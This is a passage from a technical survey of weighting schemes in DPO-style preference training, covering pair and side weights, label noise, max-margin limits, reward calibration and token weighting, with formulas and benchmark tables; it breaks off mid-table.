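Here k is the annotators' rating of how strong the preference is, τ is a constant, and q(x) is an estimate of how noisy judgements on prompt x are, limited to between 1/2 and 2. The factor on the pair's gradient is (β_0/q)σ([τk − β_0m]/q), so a stronger preference always raises it. With τk = 1 and m = 0, the factor is 1.76β_0 for the least noisy prompts and 0.31β_0 for the noisiest. When β_0m exceeds the target τk by 3, the noisiest prompts have the larger factor, 0.09β_0 compared with 0.005β_0 for the least noisy.

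Estimating q takes a lot of work because most prompts have only one pair. Khorasani and colleagues train five auxiliary policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and compare the implicit reward gaps on the held-out prompts with the strength ratings. They then train a small network to predict q from features of the prompt. They warn that q may also reflect errors in the auxiliary policies, so a high value does not prove that annotators disagree.

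The best-known reported results are for a version that also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on the HelpSteer3 dataset, this version won 68.0% of comparisons with DPO on 400 prompts and 65.3% on 800, as judged by another reward model. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO and 15.3% for SimPO. The comparison with DPO is weak evidence that the pair weights alone help, because it changes three things at once (strength ratings, prompt scales and length normalisation), and length normalisation changes the direction of each pair's gradient.

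### When the label is wrong

A misranked pair may be one that the policy gets wrong, or one that the annotator got wrong. Suppose that a share ε of labels is wrong and that the policy identifies the truly better response with probability a, independently of the label errors. By Bayes' rule, the share of misranked pairs that are mislabelled is

εa / [εa + (1 − ε)(1 − a)]

If 10% of labels are wrong and label errors are independent of the policy's errors, the share of misranked pairs that are mislabelled is 14% when the policy is right 60% of the time, 50% at 90%, and 68% at 95%. Extra weight on misranked pairs is therefore easiest to defend early in training, when most of them are the policy's own mistakes. Later, it increasingly trains the policy on the annotators' mistakes. The independence assumption also eventually fails, because a policy that has memorised a wrong label ranks that pair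 as the label does.

The experiments do not settle how much labelling errors matter. Wu and colleagues found pairs in Anthropic-HH with very negative reward gaps and took them as a hint of such errors. GPT-4 and PairRM labelled the pairs in AMaPO's experiments, presumably with some errors at an unknown rate, and AMaPO still beat SimPO after one epoch. But Deng and colleagues did not flip a known share of labels to find how much noise would cancel the gains, and the extended version lists the noise level as a factor that could affect the offset.

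A loss that allows for noise does not automatically protect against a mislabelled pair. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) gives the gradient of cDPO, a variant that assumes a share ε of labels are wrong, in which s_w − s_l is multiplied by β[σ(−βm) − ε]. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this factor reaches zero at a margin m of about 22 and is negative beyond it, which stops the policy from becoming too certain of any label. But for a badly misranked pair, the factor rises from 0.4β at the start of training towards 0.9β. This is proportionally a slightly larger increase than DPO's, from 0.5β to β.

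### What weights can do to a batch

Pair weights leave each pair's own direction alone but turn the batch update, which is a sum over pairs, towards the heavier ones.

The turn has limits. To first order, a batch changes the log-probability of any response y in proportion to

Σ_i w_i ⟨∇ log π_θ(y | x), s_w,i − s_l,i⟩

where w_i is the whole positive factor on pair i. If every inner product in the sum is negative, y becomes less likely under every choice of weights. Pair weights can therefore prevent likelihood displacement only with the help of other pairs whose gradients raise the chosen response.

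### Where very long training leads

The logistic weights keep changing as margins grow, so the pairs' shares of the total update change too. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out the end point in October 2026 for a simplified model. They freeze each pair's gradient at its initial value, Φ_i = β(s_w,i − s_l,i), so that βm_i = ⟨Φ_i, Δθ⟩, where Δθ is the total parameter change. DPO then becomes ordinary logistic regression on the vectors Φ_i. They also assume separability, meaning that some Δθ gives every pair a positive margin. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps,

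Δθ(T) = Σ_i A_i(T)Φ_i, where A_i(T) = ∫₀ᵀ σ(−βm_i) dt

Scaling up a separating Δθ always lowers the loss, so Δθ grows without bound. Its direction, Δθ/‖Δθ‖, still converges to the maximum-margin direction, which is the unit vector u that maximises the smallest ⟨u, Φ_i⟩. For large margins m, σ(−βm) is close to e^(−βm), so the pairs with the smallest margins come to dominate the update. In the limit, only these *support pairs* contribute. Sasaki and Sato take the convergence result from *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for logistic regression.

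Suppose a developer multiplies each pair's loss by a fixed positive weight c_i. For large margins, the factor on Φ_i becomes

c_i e^(−βm_i) = e^(−(βm_i − log c_i))

A fixed weight acts like a constant shift of log c_i in βm_i. A weight of 10 shifts it by 2.3, which is large early on but negligible once βm_i is in the hundreds. Fixed weights therefore change the path to the maximum-margin direction but not the direction itself. Constant offsets, such as SimPO's or the term τk, also leave the direction unchanged for the same reason.

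A factor inside the logistic function changes the limit. Dividing βm_i by a fixed q_i replaces Φ_i with Φ_i/q_i, so a support pair with q = 2 ends with twice the margin of one with q = 1. If training ever reached this limit, Khorasani and colleagues' scale would give the noisiest prompts the widest margins. Fixed per-pair values of β would also change the limit. The argument does not cover AMaPO's offsets, which are neither fixed nor bounded.

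The path can be extremely long. For two perpendicular pairs with ‖Φ_i‖ = 1 and weights of 3:1, βm_i grows at the rate c_iσ(−βm_i), which gives these angles between Δθ and the heavier pair's gradient:

| βm of the heavier pair | Angle | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 18° | Near 0 |
| 3 | 32° | 7 |
| 10 | 42° | 7,300 |
| Limit | 45° | Infinite |

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found that weights can lose their effect as real networks train. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early on, but their effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 epochs. Networks trained with different weights then agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random seed (78%). The effect also faded when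 they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the fading.

### What carries over to short runs

The limit depends on several assumptions, which hold to different degrees in ordinary fine-tuning:

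- *Frozen gradients.* Sasaki and Sato acknowledge that this approximation may fail during DPO training of large models. It is most accurate in short runs, whereas the limit needs long ones.
- *Separability.* A model with far more parameters than pairs can often meet this condition, even with some wrong labels. It fails if the same two responses appear with opposite labels. With weights of 3:1 on the two versions, βm settles at log 3, so the weights have a permanent effect.
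- *A logistic loss with no penalty on parameter size.* IPO's squared loss has a finite target instead, and weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, keeps Δθ from growing without end.
- *Plain gradient descent.* *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that the limit does not depend on the starting point, or on the step size if it is small enough. Most language-model training uses Adam, which the theory does not cover, although Byrd and Lipton saw weights fade under Adam as well.
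- *Unlimited training time.* This is the assumption that short runs violate most clearly.

Sasaki and Sato measured how unevenly A_i is distributed across pairs in real training runs. They trained on 1,000 pairs and computed the share of ΣA_i that came from the tenth of pairs with the largest A_i. If every pair had the same A_i, this share would be 10%.

| Model | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
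|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 11.8% | 41.8% | 52.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 11.2% | 39.9% | 43.8% |

After one epoch, DPO had weighted the pairs almost equally, so a developer's own weights would still have had nearly their full effect on the direction. AMaPO's experiments also used one epoch, but the comparison is imperfect because an epoch over a large dataset has many more steps than one over 1,000 pairs, which gives margins more time to separate.

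By the third epoch, a small group of difficult pairs accounted for about half of the total weight, even without an adaptive offset. If some of these pairs are mislabelled, longer training also gives the wrong labels more influence. Chosen responses can also become less likely as the margin widens. When Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs, the average log-probability gap between chosen and rejected responses grew from 11.7 to 128.6, while the chosen log-probability fell from −247 to −308.

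## Separate weights for the chosen and the rejected response

A pair weight multiplies both gradients of a preference pair by the same number. *Side weights* multiply them by two different numbers, so a plain gradient step becomes

Δθ = η(d_w s_w − d_l s_l)

with learning rate η and positive d_w and d_l. DPO sets both side weights to βσ(−βm). The overall size of the side weights affects only the length of the step, while their ratio, d_w/d_l, determines its direction.

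s_w and s_l span a plane unless they lie on one line, and every such step lies in that plane. The step points almost along s_w when d_l is close to zero, and almost along −s_l when d_w is close to zero. Other ratios of d_w to d_l give the directions in between.

In the running example, ‖s_w‖ = 1, ‖s_l‖ = 2 and the angle between s_w and s_l is 37° (cosine 0.8). Side weights can therefore point the step anywhere between s_w and −s_l, a range of 143°. To first order, the chosen response does not become less likely if the step is within 90° of s_w, and the rejected response does not become more likely if the step is within 90° of −s_l. Steps between 53° and 90° from s_w meet both conditions. DPO's step is at 117° from s_w, so it lowers the chosen response's probability.

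The directions that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely span a range of 37°, the same as the angle between the two gradients. This is true for any acute angle, so the range narrows as the gradients become closer in direction.

### The disentanglement band

Chen and colleagues express this range as limits on d_w/d_l. With ρ for the cosine, the first-order changes are

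Δ log π_θ(y_w | x) ≈ η(d_w‖s_w‖² − d_l ρ‖s_w‖‖s_l‖)

Δ log π_θ(y_l | x) ≈ η(d_w ρ‖s_w‖‖s_l‖ − d_l‖s_l‖²)

The upper expression is at least zero if d_w/d_l ≥ ρ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖. For positive ρ, the lower one is at most zero if d_w/d_l ≤ ‖s_l‖/(ρ‖s_w‖). Together these conditions give the *disentanglement band*:

ρ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ ‖s_l‖/(ρ‖s_w‖)

If ρ is zero or negative, every positive ratio meets both conditions.

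In the example, the band runs from 0.8 · 2 = 1.6 to 2/0.8 = 2.5. The table shows the effect of several ratios, with d_l = 1 and a step size of 0.01.

| d_w/d_l | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.006 | −0.024 | +0.018 |
| 2 | +0.004 | −0.008 | +0.012 |
| 3 | +0.014 | +0.008 | +0.006 |
| 5 | +0.034 | +0.040 | −0.006 |

DPO weights the two responses equally, and for this pair that ratio of 1 is too low to raise the chosen response's log-probability. A ratio of 2 raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. At 3, both rise. At 5, the rejected response rises faster than the chosen one, so the margin narrows. Equal weights prevent this to first order, but unequal weights are guaranteed to do so only within the band of ratios that raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one.

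The upper limit of the band is 1/ρ² times the lower one. This factor is 4 at a cosine of 0.5, 1.56 at 0.8, 1.11 at 0.95 and 1.02 at 0.99. Chen and colleagues recommend aiming for the middle on a logarithmic scale, because the ratio fluctuates during training and the middle leaves the most room for error. The middle is

d_w/d_l = ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖

and it does not depend on the cosine. A developer who knows only the two norms can therefore find a ratio inside the band, although the cosine still determines how accurate the estimate of the norms has to be.

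Yuan and colleagues argue that training should make the chosen response more likely when it comes from a stronger model or a human demonstration. This is less clearly desirable in the original RLHF procedure, where both responses came from models still in training.

### Where existing losses fall

Researchers had introduced unequal side weights, often for other reasons, before anyone described the band. The table gives the ratios for several losses, where a_w and a_l are the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses minus their values under the reference model, and λ is the strength of an added term that rewards or protects the chosen response's likelihood.

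| Loss | d_w/d_l |
|---|---|
| DPO, IPO, R-DPO | 1 |
| SimPO | Rejected length divided by chosen length |
| SLiC-HF | 1 + λ until the margin reaches its target, then only the chosen gradient remains |
| CPO | 1 + λ/[βσ(−βm′)], where m′ is the margin without the reference model |
| DPOP | 1 + λ/β while a_w is negative, otherwise 1 |
| DIL-BCE | σ(−a_w)/σ(a_l) |

SimPO's ratio is inside the example's band if the rejected response is between 1.6 and 2.5 times as long as the chosen one. Length can reasonably stand in for the norm, since a longer response sums more token gradients. Yuan and colleagues therefore expect SimPO to behave better than DPO when the two lengths differ greatly. But when the lengths are equal, SimPO's ratio is the same as DPO's, whatever the norms are. On the TL;DR summaries, the average log-probability per token fell for both responses under SimPO.

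Adding a chosen-likelihood term always raises the ratio, but it can raise it too far. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, CPO's ratio is 21 at m′ = 0 and never falls below 11. The ratio grows as the pair becomes better separated, because the DPO-like part of the gradient shrinks while λ stays constant. This fits the CPO runs in which both responses became more likely. The ratio depends heavily on how the developer scales the term. Averaging it over a 100-token response divides λ by 100 and lowers the ratio at m′ = 0 to 1.2. With λ = 1, SLiC-HF has a ratio of 2 while its margin term is active.

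DPOP adds a penalty to DPO that applies only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. Yuan and colleagues ran it with λ = 50. With β = 0.1, the ratio in the table then switches between 1 and 501 (or 51, if β also multiplies the penalty), and both values are outside the example's band. The penalty pushes the chosen response's probability back up once it has fallen below its starting value, but it does not counter a decline that stays above that value, such as the one in the *ACPO* run.

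SPPO, which Yuan and colleagues also tested, pulls the chosen log-probability towards a large positive constant K and the rejected one towards −K. In their form of the loss, the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight is (K − log π_θ(y_w | x))/(K + log π_θ(y_l | x)). For K = 1,000 and chosen and rejected log-probabilities of −100 and −120, it is 1.25. On TL;DR, SPPO raised the chosen log-probability and lowered the rejected one, as developers of preference losses usually intend. A modest increase in the ratio may therefore be enough to achieve this on some data.

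DIL-BCE comes from work on imitation learning and has a separate term for each response. Its ratio starts at 1. If both responses become less likely, d_w grows and d_l shrinks, so the ratio rises, and it falls if both become more likely. The loss tends to correct shifts in the ratio in either direction, which may explain why Chen and colleagues found the ratio close to the middle of the band in their Mistral 7B diagnostics. DDRO, another loss with separate terms, keeps d_w fixed at 1, so only d_l contributes to this correction. On Pythia-2.8B, DDRO's ratio was visibly outside the band.

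### Dividing each gradient by its own norm

A developer can also set the ratio to ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ directly. Yuan and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as *normalised preference optimisation*. For the DPO loss, the step becomes

Δθ = C(s_w/‖s_w‖ − s_l/‖s_l‖)

with the same C as in the DPO step. The method only rescales each gradient, but it rescales them by different factors, so their difference turns. In the running example, it halves the rejected gradient relative to the chosen one.

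Taking the inner product of the step with s_w and with s_l gives

chosen: C‖s_w‖(1 − ρ)

rejected: −C‖s_l‖(1 − ρ)

The chosen response never becomes less likely to first order, and the rejected one never becomes more likely.

Both changes shrink towards zero as the gradients align. At a cosine of 0.99, the factor 1 − ρ is 0.01, a twentieth of its value at 0.8. The normalised step also gets shorter as the cosine rises, so a higher learning rate can make up part of the reduction. For a step of fixed length, the chosen response's gain is proportional to √((1 − ρ)/2), which falls from 0.32 to 0.07 as the cosine rises from 0.8 to 0.99. At 0.99, most of the step is perpendicular to the gradients' shared direction and changes the two log-probabilities very little, though it can still affect other responses.

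No choice of side weights avoids this problem completely. When ρ reaches 1, the band narrows to a single ratio, at which both changes are zero. Pairs whose responses share most of their wording are therefore hard to handle with side weights, yet they are the most likely to need them. To do better, a method has to change s_w or s_l, or use a direction outside their plane.

Normalisation also removes the extra influence that pairs with long gradients have on a DPO batch. Yuan and colleagues suggest adjusting the learning rate accordingly, but did not test the method.

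### Reward calibration

Chen and colleagues aimed for the same ratio with *reward calibration*, a procedure that developers can add to many existing losses. It multiplies d_w by a factor α and divides d_l by α, so the product of the two side weights stays the same. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program computes the two log-probabilities and obtains the current d_w and d_l from the formula of the base loss.
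2. It estimates ‖s_w‖ and ‖s_l‖ from gradients near the output. In full fine-tuning, it uses the final layer that produces the token scores. With LoRA or its variant QLoRA, it uses the last of the added matrices.
3. It updates running averages of the logarithms of d_w, d_l and the two norms.
4. From these averages, it calculates the target r* = ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ and the current ratio r = d_w/d_l, and sets α = √(r*/r).
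5. It limits α, if necessary, so that the new ratio stays between ρr* and r*/ρ for the current cosine ρ.
6. It multiplies the chosen gradient by α and the rejected gradient by 1/α when it computes the update.

The program applies α only to the gradients, so the value of the loss does not change. It replaces a log-probability z with αz + (1 − α)sg(z), where the stop-gradient operator sg treats its argument as a constant during differentiation. This expression equals z, but its gradient is α times the gradient of z.

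In the running example under DPO, r = 1 and r* = 2, so α is about 1.41. With C = 0.01, the chosen log-probability rises by 0.0028, the rejected one falls by 0.0057, and the margin grows by 0.0085. Reward calibration protects the chosen response, but on a pair like this one it separates the two responses less than half as fast as DPO.

The output-layer estimate avoids computing the norms over every trainable parameter. Chen and colleagues compared the estimate with the full norms on Mistral 7B and found bands of similar width that followed the same trend. Averaged over eight losses, reward calibration lengthened training by about 3% on Mistral 7B and 18% on Pythia-410M. It made no clear difference on Pythia-2.8B.

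The running averages are a more serious approximation, because each pair has its own band. Suppose two pairs both have a cosine of 0.8, with norm ratios of 1 and 4. Their bands run from 0.8 to 1.25 and from 3.2 to 5. The geometric mean of the norm ratios is 2, which is in neither band. The limit in step 5 does not solve this, because it is centred on the averaged r*.

Precise tracking may matter little. Chen and colleagues tested the averaging for DPO on Pythia-2.8B by varying the momentum, the share of the old average that each update keeps, from 0.5 to 0.999. The average benchmark score stayed between 28.4 and 29.0, compared with 26.9 without calibration. At 0.999, α changes very slowly, so a well-chosen constant ratio might have done almost as well.

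### Effects on the likelihood curves

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B for one epoch on UltraFeedback, using AdamW and batches of 32 pairs. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Pythia-410M and used QLoRA for the other models.

Without calibration, the curves mostly followed the pattern the band predicts. On Pythia-410M, the ratio under DPO and IPO repeatedly dropped below the lower limit while both responses became less likely. Under CPO, it often reached or passed the upper limit, and both responses became more likely. SimPO's ratio stayed closer to the band, and its results were mixed. On Pythia-2.8B, the ratio under DPO, IPO, SimPO and TI-DPO stayed near or below the lower limit for long periods, and the likelihood of the chosen response fell further than on the smaller model.

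Calibration moved the ratio towards the middle of the band by construction, so the changes in log-probability are more useful evidence. On Pythia-2.8B, the log-probability of the chosen response no longer declined overall under most losses, while that of the rejected response continued to fall. The margin kept growing, though not always at the same rate as before. On Qwen2.5 7B, calibration steadied the gradual decline of the chosen response's log-probability under DPO and made little difference to DIL-BCE, which was already stable.

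Under CPO on Mistral 7B, however, the likelihoods of both responses fell together for short intervals even though the calibrated ratio was largely within the band. Adam, interactions between pairs and the running averages could each cause this. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the band as a condition at one moment of training, which does not guarantee that every step moves both likelihoods in the intended direction. They present these results as curves and do not report how many pairs or steps behaved as intended.

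### Effects on benchmark scores

The table shows average scores without and with reward calibration. The Pythia average covers four tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR and ARC). The other two averages also include the mathematics tests MATH and GSM8K.

| Base loss | Pythia-2.8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.9 → 28.8 | 24.3 → 36.4 | 44.8 → 45.3 |
| SimPO | 26.5 → 28.8 | 36.4 → 36.4 | 45.5 → 45.8 |
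| CPO | 29.2 → 29.5 | 35.9 → 36.3 | 45.3 → 45.3 |
| TI-DPO | 27.1 → 28.4 | 36.2 → 36.2 | 45.1 → 45.2 |
| DIL-BCE | 28.3 → 28.7 | 36.4 → 36.3 | 43.7 → 45.1 |
| DIL-LSIF | 27.4 → 28.8 | 36.2 → 36.4 | 45.1 → 45.4 |
| DDRO | 29.6 → 28.3 | 16.5 → 36.3 | 45.3 → 45.2 |

The Pythia-2.8B results are the most persuasive. IPO, which is not in the table, also improved there, from 26.7 to 29.0. Without calibration, the losses' scores varied by about three points; with it, they were all between 28.3 and 29.5. The lowest-scoring losses gained most, and DDRO, which had scored highest, lost 1.4 points. Calibration therefore seems to have prevented damage to the model's existing abilities more than it added new ones, as one would expect from a method that stops the probability of the chosen response from falling.

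The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral 7B is much less informative than it looks. The uncalibrated run scored 11.7 on MMLU-Pro and 22.7 on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, both roughly what random guessing would achieve, but it scored a normal 37.6 on GSM8K. Its MMLU-Pro, BBH and ARC scores also matched those of the uncalibrated DDRO run to two decimal places, even though the DDRO run scored zero on both mathematics tests. The DDRO model had clearly collapsed, but an error in evaluation or reporting could explain part of the DPO result. When Chen and colleagues trained for two epochs, DPO scored 36.8 without calibration and 36.9 with it.

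Apart from these two runs, no average on Mistral 7B changed by more than 0.4 points. Most changes on Qwen2.5 7B were below 0.5. The standard errors that Chen and colleagues report imply an uncertainty of about 0.7 or 0.8 points for each of these averages, if the errors on the separate tests are independent. Most differences on the larger models are therefore too small to count as improvements, but they suggest that calibration is usually harmless.

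These benchmarks mainly measure knowledge and reasoning, whereas preference training aims to produce answers that people like. On AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, the calibrated DPO version of Pythia-2.8B won 70.6% of comparisons with its baseline. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it won 70.1%. The calibrated DIL-BCE model won 51.4%. This agrees with the likelihood curves, since the likelihood of the chosen responses had fallen under DPO on this model and DIL-BCE needed less correction.

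### The gradient-imbalance argument

*Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason for putting extra weight on the chosen response. It claims that DPO concentrates too much on rejected responses, and attributes DPO's sensitivity to noisy data and distribution shift to this imbalance. *AdaDPO* builds on the same observation, which it credits to Feng and colleagues (2024).

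The argument starts by differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities. With π_w and π_l for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, the slopes are

∂L/∂π_w = −βσ(−βm)/π_w and ∂L/∂π_l = βσ(−βm)/π_l

The ratio of the loss's slope in the chosen probability to its slope in the rejected probability has magnitude π_l/π_w. When the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one, this ratio is below 1, so the loss is steeper in the rejected probability. Ma and colleagues infer that DPO updates the model mainly based on rejected responses.

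This inference leaves out a step. Training changes parameters, and a probability's gradient with respect to the parameters is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm: ∇π_w = π_w s_w. By the chain rule, the chosen response contributes

(∂L/∂π_w)∇π_w = −[βσ(−βm)/π_w] · π_w s_w = −βσ(−βm)s_w

and the rejected response contributes βσ(−βm)s_l. Both probabilities cancel. For probabilities of 0.10 and 0.02, a conversion factor a fifth as large offsets the rejected slope's fivefold steepness. DPO's side weights are equal at any pair of probabilities.

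A real imbalance would have to come from the norms of s_w and s_l, which Ma and colleagues do not measure. They treat each whole response as one option in a softmax and assume, mainly for simplicity, that the gradients of all the options' scores have about the same length and are almost perpendicular. They report that the average cosine they observed between score gradients was slightly below zero.

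Under these assumptions, their own analysis shows that a DPO step raises the chosen response's score by exactly as much as it lowers the rejected one's. If g is the common length of the score gradients, the chosen log-probability changes by Cg²(1 − π_w + π_l), which is never negative. Their theoretical model therefore cannot produce likelihood displacement or explain why real chosen responses become less likely. It may still be useful for studying how updates spread over many responses.

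*AdaDPO* is more careful. It states that DPO is already balanced with respect to log-probabilities, and deliberately introduces an imbalance there to equalise the slopes with respect to probabilities. It argues that the slope for the chosen response shrinks as that response becomes more likely, which weakens the incentive to promote it. But this effect cancels in the parameter gradient for the same reason as before. The logistic weight does shrink, but it applies equally to both responses.

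### What Balanced-DPO and AdaDPO change

Both methods give the chosen response more weight as it moves ahead of the rejected one. This could help even if the stated reason is wrong, because the disentanglement band moves towards higher ratios if the rejected gradient lengthens as training suppresses the rejected response.

Equalising the slopes exactly would require d_w/d_l = π_w/π_l. This ratio is 5 for the pair with probabilities 0.10 and 0.02, but it would be unusably large for ordinary responses of a few hundred tokens, where a log-probability gap of 20 makes it about 485 million. Both papers therefore use much milder formulas.

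Balanced-DPO multiplies the chosen term inside the loss by λ_w and the rejected term by 1 − λ_w, where

λ_w = log π_l/(log π_w + log π_l)

At the start of training, this gives d_w/d_l = log π_l/log π_w. The ratio is 1.7 for the pair above, and 1.25 if the chosen response has a log-probability of −200 and the rejected response −250. If both responses have the same average log-probability per token, the ratio equals the rejected length divided by the chosen length, which is SimPO's ratio.

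Ma and colleagues also tested a simpler version that multiplies only the chosen gradient, by a factor of 1 + log(π_w/π_l) bounded above and below. The symmetric form applies the idea of balance in both directions, so it reduces the chosen gradient when the chosen response is less likely than the rejected one, while the asymmetric form never reduces it. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, and scored the answers with separate reward and cost models. The last column gives a rate labelled S.R., presumably the share of safe responses.

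| Method | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Harm (lower is better) | S.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.69 | −1.94 | 68.2% |
| Simple version, symmetric | −0.81 | −1.82 | 67.6% |
| Simple version, asymmetric | −0.21 | −2.55 | 77.7% |
| Balanced-DPO | 0.78 | −4.13 | 86.2% |

Comparing the two simple versions helps test the theory. The symmetric one, which balances the slopes in more cases, did slightly worse than DPO, and the asymmetric one, which can only add weight to the chosen response, did clearly better. Ma and colleagues attribute the symmetric version's poor result to sudden jumps in its validation loss, but the comparison still supports adding weight to the chosen response more than it supports balancing the slopes.

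Balanced-DPO's larger gain has another possible cause. When the log-probabilities are similar, λ_w and 1 − λ_w are each about a half, so the method resembles DPO with half the value of β. This lets the policy move further from the reference model before the logistic weight fades. A DPO run with a smaller β would show how much of the gain comes from this. On Anthropic-HH, Balanced-DPO made less difference: helpfulness rose from 1.38 to 1.45, the harm score fell from −2.98 to −3.81, and S.R. rose from 78.3% to 81.9%. In a small synthetic task with 20 prompts and 20 responses, it beat DPO when all the data were available (4.45 against 4.28) but not when 40% of the prompt–response combinations were missing (4.68 against 4.71).

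AdaDPO keeps β for the rejected response and replaces it for the chosen one with

β_w = β · sg[(π_w/π_ref,w)/(π_l/π_ref,l)]

where π_ref,w and π_ref,l are the two probabilities under the reference model. The factor in brackets is e^m, so the ratio d_w/d_l starts at 1 and grows with the margin. If the norms and cosine of the running example stayed fixed, the ratio would enter the band at a margin of 0.47 and leave it at 0.92. The version used in the main experiments divides each log-probability ratio by the response's length before taking the exponential, and clips the result at a ceiling of 2. For two 200-token responses and a margin of 20, its ratio is only about 1.1.

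The experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct and UltraFeedback, and compared AdaDPO with DPO at every combination of four learning rates and four values of β. These 32 runs make the comparison fairer than one run of each method would. On AlpacaEval 2, AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 settings, but the higher raw win rate in only 9. Its answers were shorter than DPO's in 12 settings, so longer answers do not explain the gain.

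| Best result for each method | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 8.01 | 8.03 |

The differences on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench are too small to distinguish the methods. The improvement on AlpacaEval 2 is fairly consistent but modest, and all 16 comparisons share the same starting model, training data and judge. AdaDPO reached a higher ranking accuracy and a wider reward margin than DPO in the two settings for which *AdaDPO* plots training curves. The reward margin is hard to compare because its calculation uses the larger β_w. Neither measure shows whether the chosen responses became more likely.

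## Weighting individual tokens and layers

Side weights multiply a whole response's gradient by one number. But s_w and s_l are sums of token gradients, so a developer can also weight the tokens one by one. Let g_w,t and g_l,t be the gradients of the t-th token's log-probability in the chosen and the rejected response, and let u_t and v_t be their *token weights*, which are zero or positive. A plain gradient step is then

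Δθ = C(Σ_t u_t g_w,t − Σ_t v_t g_l,t)

DPO sets every token weight to 1. If all the u_t are equal and all the v_t are equal, the step is the same as with side weights. Any other choice replaces s_w and s_l with different vectors, so the step can leave the plane that s_w and s_l span.

### One pair, word by word

Suppose the chosen answer is "The shop opens at 3 today" and the rejected one is "The shop opens at 2 today". The shared opening contributes the same vector, a, to s_w and s_l, and cancels. The digits carry the preference, with gradients b_w and b_l. The two gradients of "today", c_w and c_l, are similar without being equal. The DPO step is therefore

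Δθ = C[(b_w − b_l) + (c_w − c_l)]

Suppose the model has three parameters and gives "today" a lower probability after the wrong digit than after the right one, so c_l is longer than c_w. Let a = (0, 0, 1), b_w = (1, 0, 0), b_l = (−1, 0, 0), c_w = (0, 2, 0) and c_l = (0, 4, 0). Then s_w = (1, 2, 1) and s_l = (−1, 4, 1). The table gives the first-order changes in log-probability, in units of C.

| Weights | Step | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Shared opening |
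|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | (2, −2, 0) | −2 | −10 | 0 |
| Side weights of 2:1 | (3, 0, 1) | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Zero weight on "today" | (2, 0, 0) | +2 | −2 | 0 |

Under DPO, the chosen digit gains 2 but "today" loses 4, so the chosen answer becomes less likely. Side weights of 2:1 happen to cancel the effect on "today", but they also make the shared opening more likely. A zero weight on "today" limits the change to the digits. No side weights can do this, because the effect on "today" is zero only if d_w = 2d_l, and the effect on the shared opening is zero only if d_w = d_l.

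The two responses in most real preference pairs differ in many places, so a method needs a rule for deciding which tokens matter. The rules below use gradients, word counts and the policy's confidence.

### GAW-PO

GAW-PO, which Dutulescu and colleagues published in October 2026, weakens the penalty on rejected tokens that have something in common with chosen responses. It works as follows:

1. The program attaches an adapter, a set of small added matrices, to the frozen starting model. The adapter has about 160 million parameters and never trains. It only provides a smaller space in which to measure gradients.
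2. For each pair, the program adds up the gradients of the chosen tokens, dividing each by 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. Without this division, a few surprising tokens would dominate the sum.
3. It averages these chosen directions over the whole dataset.
4. It takes the inner product of each rejected token's gradient with the pair's own chosen direction and with the dataset average. The larger of the two is the token's score, so a match with either direction protects the token.
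5. It divides the score by the largest absolute score in the same response and sets v_t = σ(−score).
6. It trains the full model on the DPO loss with these fixed weights on the rejected tokens. Every chosen token keeps a weight of 1.

The scaled score in step 5 lies between −1 and 1, so v_t lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and every rejected token keeps only part of its penalty. The average weight was 0.489, so GAW-PO is roughly a side-weight method with a ratio of 2, plus some variation between tokens. Because it reduces only the rejected side, the gradients from a shared opening no longer cancel. If v_t is 0.4 for an opening word, 0.6 of that word's gradient remains in the step and makes the word more likely. GAW-PO therefore mildly rewards the chosen response's likelihood, though its loss has no separate term for it.

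Dutulescu and colleagues took Olmo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning and trained it for one epoch on about 209,000 preference pairs. They ran each method three times and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Three of the baselines also weight tokens. TIS-DPO compares the probabilities that two contrasting models give each token. AAO matches tokens to similar ones in the other response, but doesn't take their context into account. TI-DPO, from *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, uses the size of a gradient to estimate how strongly the output depends on each token.

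| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.9 |
| KTO | 40.3 |
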